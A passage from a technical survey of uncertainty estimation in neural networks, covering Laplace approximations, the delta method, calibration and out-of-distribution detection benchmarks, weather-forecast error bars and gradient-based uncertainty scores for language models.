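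These clipped images show that valid images can produce near-certainty, but they came from a deliberate search for high confidence. On smoothed noise images without such a search, average confidence ranged from 0.46 for the MNIST network to 0.83 for the CIFAR-10 network. The theorem doesn't show how often valid images will produce near-certainty.

The ReLU result doesn't hold for some architectures, even when inputs are unbounded. Layer normalization rescales a layer's signals to a standard mean and variance, so the network is no longer affine in its outermost regions. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalization keeps the average output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded at any distance. In the paper's experiments, the outputs of small networks with layer normalization leveled off outside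 the training range, while those of standard ReLU networks continued in a straight line.

They also prove that the squared length of the parameter gradient stays bounded in the infinite-width limit. The delta method's variance is at most this squared length divided by the prior precision, so it is also bounded for a given prior. A layer-normalized network may therefore avoid extreme logits but also give a very distant input an ordinary error bar.

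On many realistic shifts, the signals inside a network shrink instead of growing. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise and photographs replaced by sketches. As the shift increased, the predictions tended toward the constant that would minimize the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this constant is the frequency of each class in the training data, so confidence usually falls even without correction.

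Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produced signals that overlapped less with the directions the next layer's weights respond to. The signals therefore weakened from layer to layer until the bias terms dominated the output. There were exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

This shrinkage can make a last-layer error bar misleading, because halving the features without changing their direction also halves the error bar. In the running example, this is like moving from d = 1 to d = 0.5, which lowers the corrected confidence from 0.81 to 0.71 but also narrows the logit's error bar from 1.5 to 0.75. A detector based on confidence would correctly treat the input as less certain, while one based on the width of the error bar would treat it as more certain. If the features also turn toward directions that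 the training data left unconstrained, the error bar can widen instead.

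## Testing the estimate on shifted data

A benchmark on shifted data can test error bars for calibration and, separately, for ranking, meaning whether unfamiliar inputs get wider bars than familiar ones. In published tests, Laplace approximations have clearly improved calibration under shift but hardly improved ranking. Even an estimate that does well on both can miss bias, the error that all plausible weight vectors share.

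### Choosing the data

The first step is to set the prior precision, since it largely determines the error bars for unfamiliar inputs. Tuning it on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test images would partly determine the test's result. Daxberger and colleagues note that some earlier work on Laplace approximations used OOD data for tuning.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to image classifiers, keeps tuning and test data separate. For CIFAR-10, it sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning, plus 1,000 images from 20 TinyImageNet classes that don't appear in the OOD test sets. It also excludes 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 photographs of scenes because their content overlaps with the CIFAR classes.

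Results for a CIFAR-100 classifier show how much it can help to tune on data that resembles the test data. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a separate set of OOD images, which in this case resembled TinyImageNet, one of the two near OOD test sets. It reached a near OOD AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.803 for the plain softmax confidence. On the far OOD sets, AUROC rose only from 0.778 to 0.814, and several methods that used no OOD training images did better.

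The second step is to collect shifts of different strengths.

| Shift | Example for a CIFAR-10 classifier | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, from mild to severe | Blurred or noisy photographs of the same ten classes | Accuracy and calibration |
| Near OOD | Other objects from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | AUROC and false positives |
| Far OOD | Digits, house numbers, textures and scenes | AUROC and false positives |

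Blurring a photo of a cat doesn't change its correct label, so calibration still has a clear meaning for corrupted images. An apple belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, so a CIFAR-10 classifier will label it wrongly however confident it is. For images outside the training classes, researchers usually report average confidence instead of calibration.

The third step is to choose baselines: the plain softmax confidence, a score based on the distance between an input's features and those of the training data, and an ensemble. The first two should use the same trained network as the estimate, because the quality of the classifier affects every score. For example, *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports an OOD AUROC of 0.802 for its own method on CIFAR-10, with a classifier that is 86% accurate. In OpenOOD, the plain softmax confidence of a 95% accurate classifier has an AUROC of 0.880 on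 near OOD images. The two papers used different test sets, but the comparison shows why a method's AUROC means little without a baseline from the same network. An ensemble needs several times as much computation, and Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at equal computation where possible.

### Measuring ranking and calibration separately

Suppose a two-class classifier receives two familiar inputs and two unfamiliar ones. The next table shows its confidence, computed with MacKay's formula, first with the original logit variances and then with every variance multiplied by 100.

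| Input | Logit | Variance | Confidence | Confidence with 100 times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar A | 4 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Familiar B | 3 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Unfamiliar C | 4 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Unfamiliar D | 3 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The unfamiliar input has the larger variance in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Multiplying every variance by 100 doesn't change the order, so the AUROC stays the same, but the average confidence on the familiar inputs drops from 0.96 to 0.72. If the classifier classifies 96% of such inputs correctly, that confidence is far too low. Dividing every variance by 100 would also leave the AUROC unchanged, but it would raise the confidence for input D to 0.95.

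Rescaling the variance is sure to preserve the order of the scores only when the score is the variance itself. If the score is the corrected confidence, rescaling can change the order because it changes the variance's effect relative to the logit's.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a system in use needs a single one. A common measure sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs, then counts the false positives, the ordinary inputs that it also flags. Other papers set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs and count the OOD inputs that get through. Both measures are called "false positive rate at 95%", but they can differ greatly. Suppose the scores are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ordinary inputs, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for OOD inputs. The AUROC is 0.91. Catching 95% of the OOD inputs means flagging 61% of the ordinary ones, while accepting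 95% of the ordinary inputs lets through 25% of the OOD ones.

Calibration also needs more than one measure. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier can get a perfect expected calibration error by ignoring its input and always returning the frequency of each class. The Brier score penalizes such a classifier. It sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0, and an even guess among ten classes scores 0.90.

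### Calibration on corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on 80 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, made with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The table shows the median expected calibration error across the corruptions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the corruptions exceed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
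|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout in all layers | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant fitted to validation data. It helps with mild corruptions, but its error on CIFAR-10 more than triples between the median and the upper quartile. In a separate test on advertising data with some input categories replaced at random, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

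The ensemble's advantage is largest for severe corruptions, and five networks were enough to get most of it. Doubling the number of filters in a network did not improve its calibration under medium and strong shifts, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from having more weights.

The study did not include a Laplace approximation. The closest method it tested was variational inference on the last layer, which also puts a Gaussian over that layer's weights but fits it differently. It was about as poorly calibrated as the plain softmax on both datasets. This is a reason to test last-layer Laplace carefully, though it doesn't show how well calibrated Laplace would be.

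The comparison also shows a risk in relying on MNIST. Variational inference over all layers was the most robust method on MNIST, but the researchers struggled to get it to work on ImageNet and text. Otherwise, the methods ranked mostly the same across datasets.

### Laplace approximations under shift

Daxberger and colleagues ran similar tests with two Laplace approximations over the last layer. The default uses a Kronecker-factored Gauss-Newton matrix, and the other uses the full empirical Fisher matrix. The table shows the mean confidence on OOD images and the AUROC for detecting them, both averaged over several OOD test sets.

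| Method | MNIST, confidence | MNIST, AUROC | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 75.0% | 0.965 | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Laplace, default | 67.5% | 0.962 | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Laplace, empirical Fisher | 56.1% | 0.964 | 55.7% | 0.924 |
| Variational inference | 73.2% | 0.958 | 58.8% | 0.887 |
| Ensemble | 65.7% | 0.975 | 65.4% | 0.940 |

The empirical Fisher version lowers confidence on OOD images by about 20 percentage points but changes the AUROC by no more than 0.003, which is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, variational inference lowers confidence by 17 points but makes detection worse. The ensemble lowers confidence less than the empirical Fisher version does but has the highest AUROC on both datasets.

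The empirical Fisher version may have low confidence because its matrix underestimates how much closely fitted data constrain the weights. This makes the Gaussian too wide, which lowers confidence on all inputs. Consistent with this, it was the best calibrated method under shift but slightly worse than the default on ordinary test images. Its results may also be somewhat optimistic, because Daxberger and colleagues selected it for its robustness to shift in an earlier comparison on the same kinds of image data.

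The default version was also tested on five more realistic shifts, including tumor images from new hospitals, satellite photographs from other regions and years, and product reviews by new users. It was much better calibrated than the trained weights alone and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling and ensembles.

Temperature scaling makes the same adjustment to every input, so performing as well as temperature scaling does not show that the Laplace approximation can detect unfamiliar inputs. One way to check is to choose a temperature that gives the same average confidence as the Laplace approximation on ordinary validation data, then compare the two methods' calibration on shifted data. If the Laplace approximation is still better calibrated there, its variances contain useful information about individual inputs. If not, most of its improvement comes from lowering confidence on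 all inputs.

### Near and far OOD detection

Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows that detection scores for the same classifier can vary widely. The table gives the AUROC for some methods that need no retraining.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Softmax confidence after temperature scaling | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.771 | 0.876 |
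| Mahalanobis distance between features | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| GradNorm | 0.549 | 0.576 | 0.730 | 0.903 |

One dataset is too few to judge a detector, because no score is best in every setting. ASH, which removes weak signals from a late layer before computing its score, is the best of these on ImageNet and among the worst on CIFAR-10. Its lead on ImageNet also shrank when a transformer replaced the convolutional network. A nearest-neighbor distance is a strong baseline for CIFAR-10 but falls behind the plain softmax on near OOD images for ImageNet.

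The comparison does not include a Laplace approximation. GradNorm is loosely related to the delta method, since it uses the length of a gradient with respect to the weights. But it differentiates a loss that compares the output probabilities with a uniform distribution, and it treats a long gradient as a sign of a familiar input. The delta method differentiates a logit and, all else being equal, gives a wider error bar when the gradient is longer. GradNorm's near-chance results on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence about the delta method, but they show that gradient length can be a poor guide to unfamiliarity.

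Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test, which counts corrupted and restyled images of known classes as ordinary inputs. They consider it a fault for a detector to flag a blurry photo of a dog as unknown, because a person would still call it a dog. On ImageNet, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far ones.

That standard suits a detector of new classes but not an error bar. In the harder test, the classifier was 54% accurate on the images counted as ordinary, down from 76% on the standard test images. A well-calibrated classifier should be less confident on the corrupted images, even though lower confidence makes them harder to tell apart from new classes and so lowers the AUROC.

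Recent comparisons have added little evidence about Laplace methods. Gillis and Trappenberg rate last-layer Laplace as close to or below the softmax baseline for OOD detection and as medium for calibration, and they give ensembles the top rating for both. Their ratings are judgments based on earlier papers, with the one for last-layer Laplace based on the 2020 study by Kristiadi and colleagues, and they do not cover linearized Laplace over the whole network. Ray and Srivastava tested ten established methods, none of them a Laplace approximation.

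*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out Laplace methods, but its results support measuring each property separately. It compares a Gaussian process output layer, dropout and ensembles on three datasets, using networks that replace slow engineering simulations, such as those of airflow around a car. One network learned from cars with sloping rear ends and then made predictions for other body shapes. The ranking of the methods depended on the dataset and on whether they were judged on calibration, finding the largest errors or responding to unfamiliar shapes.

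### How error bars change with more data

Another test is to compute the error bars with increasing amounts of training data. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* did this for linearized Laplace on a simple two-class problem, using a small network, its full Gauss-Newton matrix and between 5 and 500 training examples. As the number of examples N grew, the average variance of the logits on ordinary test inputs came closer to falling as 1/N for all prior precisions between 0.001 and 1.

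The paper also notes an exception: an input keeps its full prior variance if its gradient is orthogonal to all the training gradients, as in the earlier example with two weights. Most unfamiliar inputs probably lie between these extremes. The table extends the two-weight example to larger training sets and adds a gradient that lies mostly along the constrained weight. The noise variance and prior precision are both still 1.

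| Training examples | Familiar gradient (1, 0) | Mixed gradient (0.995, 0.1) | Unfamiliar gradient (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 1 |

The mixed gradient has twice the variance of the familiar one with 100 training examples and about 100 times as much with 10,000, because only the familiar part's contribution to the variance keeps shrinking. A variance that levels off as the training set grows therefore depends mostly on the prior, and its size is only as trustworthy as the chosen prior precision.

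For larger networks, the evidence comes mainly from other methods. Uncertainty estimated with dropout on corrupted CIFAR-10 images also followed power laws in the number of training examples. But the rates varied with the training method, and under one optimizer epistemic uncertainty rose with more data.

The paper also applied a Laplace approximation to Phi-2, a small language model, while fine-tuning it on two text datasets. The uncertainty stayed flat regardless of how much fine-tuning data the researchers used. They suggest that the model had already learned so much in its original training that the new data made little difference. Nearly all of the variance may instead have come from the prior, which can happen when a classifier is almost certain of its training labels. Repeating the test with half the prior precision would help distinguish the two explanations, because the variance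 should roughly double if it comes from the prior.

### Should a good estimate detect OOD inputs?

Researchers disagree about what a poor OOD benchmark result means. Some expect a useful uncertainty estimate to rise on unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, want a classifier to spread its probabilities out on completely unrelated data, as a sign that the model "knows what it does not know". *Trust Issues* (2020) applies the same standard to tables of medical data and concludes that uncertainty estimates do not detect OOD inputs reliably.

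Others reply that Bayesian uncertainty depends on which functions remain plausible after training, not on how far an input is from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning argued in 2021 that even exact Bayesian inference does not necessarily make a neural network good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

A simple linear classifier illustrates the disagreement. Suppose it uses temperature to predict whether fresh water at sea level is frozen, and all its training examples lie between −5 °C and 5 °C. A reading of −40 °C is far outside that range, but every plausible boundary is close to 0 °C, so the classifier correctly gives a probability near 1 that the water is frozen. A wider error bar would make this prediction less useful.

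If the thermometer reads −400 °C, it must be broken, because that is below absolute zero. The classifier is again nearly certain, but its prediction is worthless. Uncertainty about the boundary cannot distinguish the two readings, because it concerns how temperature relates to ice, not whether a reading is valid. Similarly, an image classifier's probabilities assume that the image belongs to one of the known classes, so they do not measure how likely that assumption is to hold.

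Suppose a linearized Laplace approximation gives images of house numbers the same error bars as the photographs the network was trained on. If the error bars are meant to catch unfamiliar images, they have failed, and the user needs another score or a separate detector.

If the purpose is to describe the plausible functions, the result does not show what went wrong. For a small network, a reference posterior could identify the cause. If the reference gives wide error bars for house numbers, the error comes from the linear expansion, the Gaussian or the simplified covariance. If the reference error bars are also narrow, the approximation is accurate and a better one would not help. The user would then have to change the prior or the network, or accept that the plausible functions agree.

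A good result on an out-of-distribution (OOD) detection benchmark is limited evidence that the approximation is accurate, because nearest-neighbor distance also detects many OOD images without estimating a posterior. The benchmark fairly tests whether a system can reject strange inputs, but it is a poor test of whether g(x)'S g(x) is the right variance.

### When all plausible models are wrong

Suppose someone uses the fresh-water classifier on seawater, which freezes at about −2 °C. At −1 °C, fresh water is frozen but seawater is not. If the logit for "frozen" is 6 with an error bar of 0.1, the classifier assigns 99.8% probability to the wrong answer. Every plausible boundary for fresh water puts −1 °C on the frozen side, so an ensemble or an exact posterior would be just as confident.

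An OOD detector would not help either, because a temperature of −1 °C is well within the training range. If the seawater and fresh water readings have the same distribution of temperatures, any score computed from the temperature alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

More training data makes the problem worse, because it reduces the variance but not the bias. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a slightly curved function, the line is off by 9.8 at x = 10. With five observations, the error bar is 3.2, so the line is off by about three error bars. With 500 observations at the same positions, the error bar shrinks to 0.32, and the same miss is about 31 error bars.

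The classifier could detect the change if its inputs included salinity. Every training example would have zero salinity, so the data would not constrain the weight on salinity. Suppose that weight is zero after training and has a prior standard deviation of 1. At a typical salinity of 35 grams per kilogram, the logit's error bar would be 35, and MacKay's formula would lower the confidence from 99.8% to 57%. A local linear estimate can therefore detect a change in the inputs along a direction that the training data did not constrain, but not a change that is missing from the inputs.

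Tangsali and colleagues warn of the same problem in ensembles. Their Gaussian process includes an extra variance term fitted to the errors that remain after training. Because the simulations contain no random noise, the researchers interpret this term as the model's own error. The term can account for typical errors on familiar inputs, but it may be too small under a new shift.

The most direct way to find bias is to collect correct answers for some of the shifted inputs. Even a small sample can reveal a large error. If a classifier averages 99% confidence but gets only 80 of 100 shifted examples right, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 4 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 19-point gap.

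## Models that run for many steps: language, weather and image generation

Some models produce a result by running the same network many times. A language model adds one token (a word or part of a word) per step, a weather model turns each forecast into the input for the next one, and many image generators remove noise from a picture over hundreds of steps. We can still apply a local linear estimate to the whole process by differentiating the final result with respect to the weights. But every step adds nonlinearity, and the later inputs come from the model instead of real data.

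### How errors compound

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, give the example of a network that predicts a patient's chance of surviving the next year, when a doctor wants the chance of surviving ten years. If the yearly survival rate p stays the same, the ten-year rate is p¹⁰. Training a network on ten-year outcomes would mean waiting nine more years for the data.

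Suppose 18 of 20 patients survived the year. The estimated one-year survival rate p is then 0.9, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/20) = 0.067. The ten-year rate is p¹⁰ = 0.35, and its derivative with respect to p is 10p⁹ = 3.87, so the delta method gives a standard error of 3.87 × 0.067 = 0.26. The 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.86, although a survival rate cannot be negative.

The error bar itself is almost right. The table compares it with the results researchers would get if they repeatedly drew groups of 20 patients and the true yearly rate were 0.9.

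| Years | Linear estimate | Average and spread across groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.90 ± 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.59 ± 0.22 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.35 ± 0.26 | 0.43 ± 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.12 ± 0.18 | 0.26 ± 0.30 |

At ten years, the main errors are in the average and in the assumed symmetry. At twenty years, the error bar is also much too small. We can get a better ten-year interval by computing the error bar on the logit of p, passing both ends through the sigmoid, and raising the results to the tenth power. This gives 0.02 to 0.78, close to the 0.03 to 0.73 from an exact Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior on p.

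The delta method becomes more accurate with more data. In simulations of this example, Schmitt and colleagues found that it gave reasonable variances with more than about ten cases, and the median of its estimates closely followed the actual variance. A bootstrap with ten refits was more erratic. They also prove that for a Gaussian posterior whose covariance shrinks like 1/N, the delta method's error in the variance shrinks at least as fast as N^−1.5. Since the variance shrinks like 1/N, the relative error goes to zero.

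Longer predictions need more data. For p raised to the power T, with Gaussian uncertainty about p, the second-order term increases the linear variance by a fraction of (T − 1)²(1 − p)/(2pN), which is 23% for ten years (T = 10) and 20 patients (N = 20). Doubling the number of years therefore takes about four times as many patients to keep the relative error the same.

Each step also uses the same weights, so the errors do not average out. If p is too high, it is too high in all ten years. Treating the yearly errors as independent would give an error bar of 0.08 instead of 0.26. Differentiating the final result avoids this mistake because the chain rule adds up the effect of each weight across all the steps.

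Some processes, such as the weather, amplify small differences. Suppose each step doubles a number, adds a weight w and keeps only the fractional part, so the result jumps whenever the sum crosses a whole number. After T steps, the derivative with respect to w is 2^T − 1. If w has an error bar of 0.001, the linear error bar is 0.03 after five steps, which is accurate. After ten steps it is 1.02, although the result always lies between 0 and 1 and its true spread is about 0.29. After twenty steps it is over 1,000. The process is exactly linear between jumps, as a ReLU network is between switches, so the jumps cause all of the error in the linear estimate.

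Later inputs can also drift away from the training data. The chain rule accounts for small changes in those inputs, but not for bias. If every plausible weight vector pushes a forecast toward the same unrealistic state, the error bar can stay narrow even as the forecast reaches that state.

### Weather forecasts

Schmitt and colleagues tested the method on GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and can be run repeatedly to forecast up to ten days. They retrained a smaller version with half as many layers and a grid spacing of 4 degrees instead of 0.25, and also trained a convolutional network. The training data covered 1979 to 2013 and the test data 2018 to 2021.

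They computed error bars for 126 quantities per network at six capital cities. These included rainfall and the cube of the wind speed, which is roughly proportional to wind turbine power, one to five days ahead. They also included average rainfall and maximum temperature over areas of different sizes, five days ahead. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps. The covariance S depends only on how the network was trained, so the same S works for every quantity and only the gradient must be recomputed.

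The comparison included an ensemble of ten networks and dropout with ten runs per forecast. The researchers measured how well each method's error bars correlated with the actual errors, how quickly the average error fell when they removed the most uncertain forecasts, and how probable the observed weather was given the error bars. The ensemble gave the best estimates on average, but the delta method's were of similar quality and took the least computation.

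| | Delta method | Ensemble of 10 | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks to train | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Computation per forecast | One gradient | 10 runs | 10 runs |
| Memory, relative to one network | 2 times | 10 times | Same |

The comparison with dropout is partly unfair because GraphCast was trained without dropout, and the researchers added it only for the test.

The results do not show that the raw error bars have the right size. For the third measure, the researchers multiplied each variance by one constant and added another, both fitted to data from 2014 to 2017. The other two measures depend on how the error bars vary between forecasts, not on their overall scale. The test weather also came from the years soon after the training period, so the results provide little evidence about unprecedented conditions.

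S was diagonal in these tests. For each quantity, the researchers separately chose a value between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁹ to add to the curvature entries of S. Adding a very large value makes S nearly proportional to the identity matrix. Rescaling each layer's contribution to fit validation data improved the results further.

The Adam optimizer already stores an average squared gradient for each weight, which can serve as a diagonal curvature matrix without a separate pass over the training data. But these are gradients of whole batches rather than single examples. If the code sums the loss over 32 examples with unrelated gradients, the stored values are about 32 times too large, and the error bars are almost six times too small. Rescaling the error bars on validation data would correct this.

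The formula can also be interpreted without assuming a Gaussian over the weights. If S is the inverse of the empirical Fisher matrix, the formula gives the Mahalanobis distance between the output's gradient at the test input and the loss gradients of the training examples. This distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training gradients vary little. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the variance is large if and only if the input is out-of-distribution. This is true only if "out-of-distribution" is defined by distance between gradients, because an unusual input with a small gradient still gets a small variance.

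Some procedures repeat a step until the result stops changing. The implicit function theorem gives the derivative of the final result without differentiating through every repetition. This method gave reasonable error bars for the vibration properties of five masses connected by springs, with 11 uncertain parameters.

The final value can still be a strongly nonlinear function of the model's parameters. Suppose each step multiplies a number by w and adds 1, where w is 0.9 with an error bar of 0.02. The number settles at 1/(1 − w) = 10, and the linear estimate of its error bar is 2. Two of these error bars on each side give a range of 6 to 14, but moving w by two of its own error bars, to 0.86 and 0.94, gives a range of 7.1 to 16.7.

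### Language models without their training data

Computing S requires training data, which developers of large language models rarely release. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore replace S with the identity matrix, which reduces g'Sg to the squared length of the gradient. For an answer with several tokens, they differentiate the average probability of its tokens. The calculation needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

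This score keeps the answer's tokens fixed and measures how much their probabilities would change if the weights changed, not whether the model would write a different answer. A small change in the weights could change the first token and so everything after it, but a derivative cannot capture such a jump.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a single uncertain word. In a 20-token answer where only the date has a nonzero gradient, the answer's score is 1/400 of the score the date would get alone. Because the score uses probabilities instead of logits, saturation also makes it small for tokens the model is nearly sure of.

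The researchers give three reasons for using the identity matrix:

- Substitute data can distort the covariance, making the model look certain about whatever topics the data happen to cover.
- Most eigenvalues of a large network's curvature matrix are close to zero, so after inversion the prior precision, or a constant added for numerical stability, determines the variance in most directions.
- Methods that ignore curvature have worked well on related tasks, such as tracing a model's behavior back to training examples.

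The second reason is weaker than it looks, because familiar inputs depend on the few directions with large eigenvalues. In the earlier regression example with two weights, the variance was 0.0099 for a familiar gradient and 1 for an unfamiliar one of the same length, whereas the identity matrix gives both a variance of 1. A covariance can therefore resemble the identity in nearly every direction and still differ from it in the few that distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

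### Testing substitute data

To test the first reason, the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort posts into 20 newsgroups. They computed last-layer covariances from 200 posts on a single topic and compared the variances with those from a reference covariance that pooled all topics. The table shows the ratio of each variance to the reference, scaled so that each row averages 1. A covariance that differed from the reference only by a constant factor would give 1.00 in every column.

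| Covariance from | Science posts | Computer posts | Recreation posts | Politics and religion posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics, small sample | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| Identity matrix | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Science only | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 1.46 |
| Computers only | 0.65 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 1.88 |
| Recreation only | 0.84 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 1.15 |
| Politics and religion only | 1.01 | 1.88 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

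Each single-topic covariance gave its lowest ratio on its own topic. The identity matrix also preserved the ranking of individual posts better: its Spearman correlation with the reference was 0.979, against 0.920 to 0.962 for the single topics. Adding topics did not reliably help, since only two of the ten covariances built from two or three topics varied less across topics than the identity did. The small sample from all four topics had the highest correlation, 0.984, so representative data are still preferable when available.

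The reference may have favored the identity matrix. The last layer had 15,380 weights, and each example adds only one direction to an empirical Fisher matrix. If the researchers used that matrix in its usual form, with about a thousand examples at most, more than 14,000 directions would have kept their prior variance in the reference too. The test posts also came from the same newsgroups as the training data, so the experiment did not test the identity matrix on unfamiliar topics.

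### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Grünefeld and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts wrong answers from four language models released in 2023 and 2024. TriviaQA has questions about facts, such as the title of an autobiography, and TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The aleatoric score in the table is the average of p(1 − p) over the answer's tokens and requires no gradient. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how evenly they are spread over the groups.

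| Score | TriviaQA, AUROC | TruthfulQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own rating of its answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Aleatoric score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic score (squared gradient length) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both scores | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The epistemic score alone performs about as well as guessing. On TruthfulQA, adding it to the aleatoric score raised the AUROC by 0.027, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.054. On TriviaQA, the gain was 0.006 and could easily be due to chance. Most of the combined score's performance therefore comes from the probabilities.

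The researchers suggest that a model can memorize a false fact as firmly as a true one, so that its weights leave little uncertainty about a wrong answer. In TruthfulQA, a popular answer instead competes with a true one, and plausible weight vectors may rank the two differently. This would explain why a model's rating of its own answer works well on TriviaQA but poorly on TruthfulQA, where the popular misconception also distorts the rating.

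The main advantage of the gradient score is speed. It took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer, while the methods that sample more answers took 3 to 11 seconds.

The score did not transfer between models. When the researchers trained a classifier to predict correctness from the scores of three models and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. They point out that each model has its own unknown scale, since the identity matrix could be multiplied by any constant.

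A difference in scale cannot fully explain the failure, though. Because the classifier's only input is one score, it can only rank the fourth model's answers by increasing or decreasing gradient length, and rescaling the gradients changes neither ranking. An AUROC below 0.5 means the classifier learned the wrong direction. On TruthfulQA, for example, Phi-4 had an AUROC of 0.63 with a classifier trained on its own answers and 0.37 with one trained on the other models' answers, because the second classifier reversed the ranking. Dividing by the squared length of the weight vector did not help.

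Users would therefore need labeled answers from their own model to learn whether a large gradient indicates a wrong answer or a right one. Even then, that relationship may not be stable. On TriviaQA, a classifier trained on Phi-4's own answers had an AUROC of only 0.42, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Laplace approximations for fine-tuned language models

Users who fine-tune a model have their own training data, so they can compute a covariance for the weights they change. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), these weights form pairs of small matrices, while the original weights stay frozen. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) applies linearized Laplace to these matrices after fine-tuning, a method called Laplace-LoRA. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, this leaves about 6 million weights to treat as uncertain.

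Even these matrices have one long side, and an ordinary Kronecker factor would be about as large as the original weight matrix, so the researchers store a low-rank version of the factor. Sampling the logits gave considerably better predictions than closed formulas, including the extended probit formula, perhaps because the formulas ignore correlations between logits. Daxberger and colleagues had found the opposite for the probit formula in their tests.

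The tests used multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which the model answers with a single token, so errors cannot compound over a long answer.

The next table shows results for a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The ARC sets contain similar questions. The last four rows are subjects from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The accuracy figures and the last column are for Laplace-LoRA applied to all the small matrices.

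| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error, trained weights only | Ensemble of 3 | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace, all matrices | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 79% | 0.161 | 0.133 | 0.158 | 0.064 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Easy | 79% | 0.158 | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.062 | 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 69% | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.213 | 0.088 | 0.90 |
| Health | 49% | 0.342 | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.179 | 1.50 |
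| Computer science | 45% | 0.342 | 0.304 | 0.303 | 0.158 | 1.35 |
| Engineering | 39% | 0.384 | 0.317 | 0.397 | 0.255 | 1.58 |
| Law | 37% | 0.352 | 0.327 | 0.336 | 0.247 | 1.74 |

(The ensemble's value for OpenBookQA comes from the paper's main comparison, because the comparison under shift repeats a value from another dataset.)

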